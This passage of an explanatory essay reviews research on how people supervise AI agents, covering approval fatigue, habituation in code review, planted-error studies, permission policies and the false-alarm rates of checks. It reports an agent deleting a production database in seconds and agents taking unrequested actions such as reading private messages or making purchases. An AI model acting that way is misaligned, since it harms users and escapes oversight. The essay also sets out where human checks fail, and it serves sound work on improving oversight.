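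But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people supervise as closely as before. Once people switch off approval requests, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people paid less attention overall. The Decoder also points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

Habit plays some part. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the real level of care may be lower. One practitioner said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

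Both explanations can be true of the same person. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets three or four agents work in parallel and checks on them when needed, but reviews each step when the work affects other teams. This division is sensible for edits that are easy to undo, but watching can't replace a check before an irreversible action. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, too fast for most people to notice and interrupt.

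Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues favor habit as the explanation because comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest reviews, and reviewers whose approval rate rose more tended to comment less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study didn't measure code quality directly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of AI code review, found that approval gradually rose but the language of the reviews didn't deteriorate as its researchers had expected. Planted errors are more informative here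 than approval rates because the researchers know what a good reviewer should have found.

### People who check and still miss the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the work of a coding agent that 36 people supervised. Each person completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it had an error that made the provided tests fail, and in the remaining two, it had a silent error that the tests didn't catch. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

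People fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases. Most of the others had not just skipped the work:

| What people did in the 71 cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

A useful check has to give a different result if the suspected error is there, but many people chose checks that would have passed either way. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the provided example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

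They also couldn't tell from their confidence that they had missed something. In 79% of the failed cases with a confidence rating, people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

Sending people fewer requests doesn't automatically make them more careful either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

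| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model approves some, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who set rules chose "ask me" for 81% of them, then approved most of what the agent asked to do. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through under this design, people had approved 133. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test that. The comparison between groups is also imperfect because the participants who joined later were all put in the group with rules.

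These people blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, but the two results measure different things. Bad actions made up more than a third of Yan's requests, so people often had reason to pay attention. Many of those actions were also bad only as a matter of taste; a traveller might want $12 insurance, for example.

### Why daily use teaches so little

In most alarm experiments, something goes wrong in half of the trials and people learn the right answer within seconds. Daily work offers neither.

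Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, one action in 200 is based on a mismatch, and a check raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. The user sees about ten false alarms a day. If the check catches 95% of mismatches, it also gives a true alarm about every two days and misses a mismatch about every 40 days. If it catches only 50%, true alarms and misses each occur about every four days.

The second check is much worse, but both give the user ten false alarms a day. To notice the difference, the user has to recognize the true alarms and discover the misses. A miss may surface weeks later, when somebody needs a deleted file, and by then people may not connect it to the check.

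If a user blocks a command, nobody finds out what it would have done, so even a block that prevented a disaster can feel like another interruption. Users who approve a dangerous command that happens to do no harm come away thinking that approving it was fine.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Planted test errors are the best way to measure whether people notice a problem, because they create known cases at a convenient rate and needn't do any damage. Anthropic changed only the text of the request, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. The method needs many cases, so it is more useful for judging a team or a design than for grading individuals. If one person catches 3 out of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

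There is less evidence that planted errors make people better reviewers. Halfway through Dissanayake's experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They checked no more often but recognized more of the errors. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since no group continued without feedback. One participant had also begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". That suspicion would be useful at work, but it might fade if the traps stopped.

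Seeing a single visible failure seems to help people fix silent errors only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the fading as suggestive. If it is real, regular reminders should work better than one warning at the start.

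Showing people a check's track record addresses the learning problem directly, but it remains largely untested for coding agents. Yu and colleagues propose, but didn't test, showing reviewers how their approval rate changes alongside later defects and flagging long runs of approvals for a second look. The record should give separate figures for alarms and silences, because a check can be right on 90% of all actions even when nearly all its alarms are false, as in the first example. Even accurate feedback may not be enough. Wiczorek's students received it after every trial, yet they would have done better by simply following the cues.

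In theory, grading warnings by certainty should help. In the first example, a second, independent check would confirm about 145 of the alarms, and 31% of those are real, compared with only about 0.3% of the other 898. If people act on a share of each group equal to the share that is real, they will stop about 14 of the 50 mismatches, instead of the two they would stop without grading, while acting on the same number of alarms. They would stop even more by acting on every confirmed alarm.

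In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a display that marked each requirement of a task as met, unknown or contradicted. They found errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but their accuracy hardly changed (77% compared with 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a mistaken agent could mark a requirement as met when it wasn't. A graded warning should come from a check that doesn't share the agent's mistake.

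Asking fewer questions may help by saving attention for the important ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows in a simulation that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can increase the number of dangerous actions that get through. But the simulation contains no human data, and Yan's results show that people can approve more even when they get fewer requests. Which actions reach a person may matter more than how many. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that operate computers, in which the method of oversight had a larger effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well users corrected them.

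Training in the work may help people catch an agent's errors more than experience with agents does. In Dissanayake's experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern makes sense, because people need to know how a refund should work to think of testing one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. If so, people who check agents' work should regularly do some of that work themselves.
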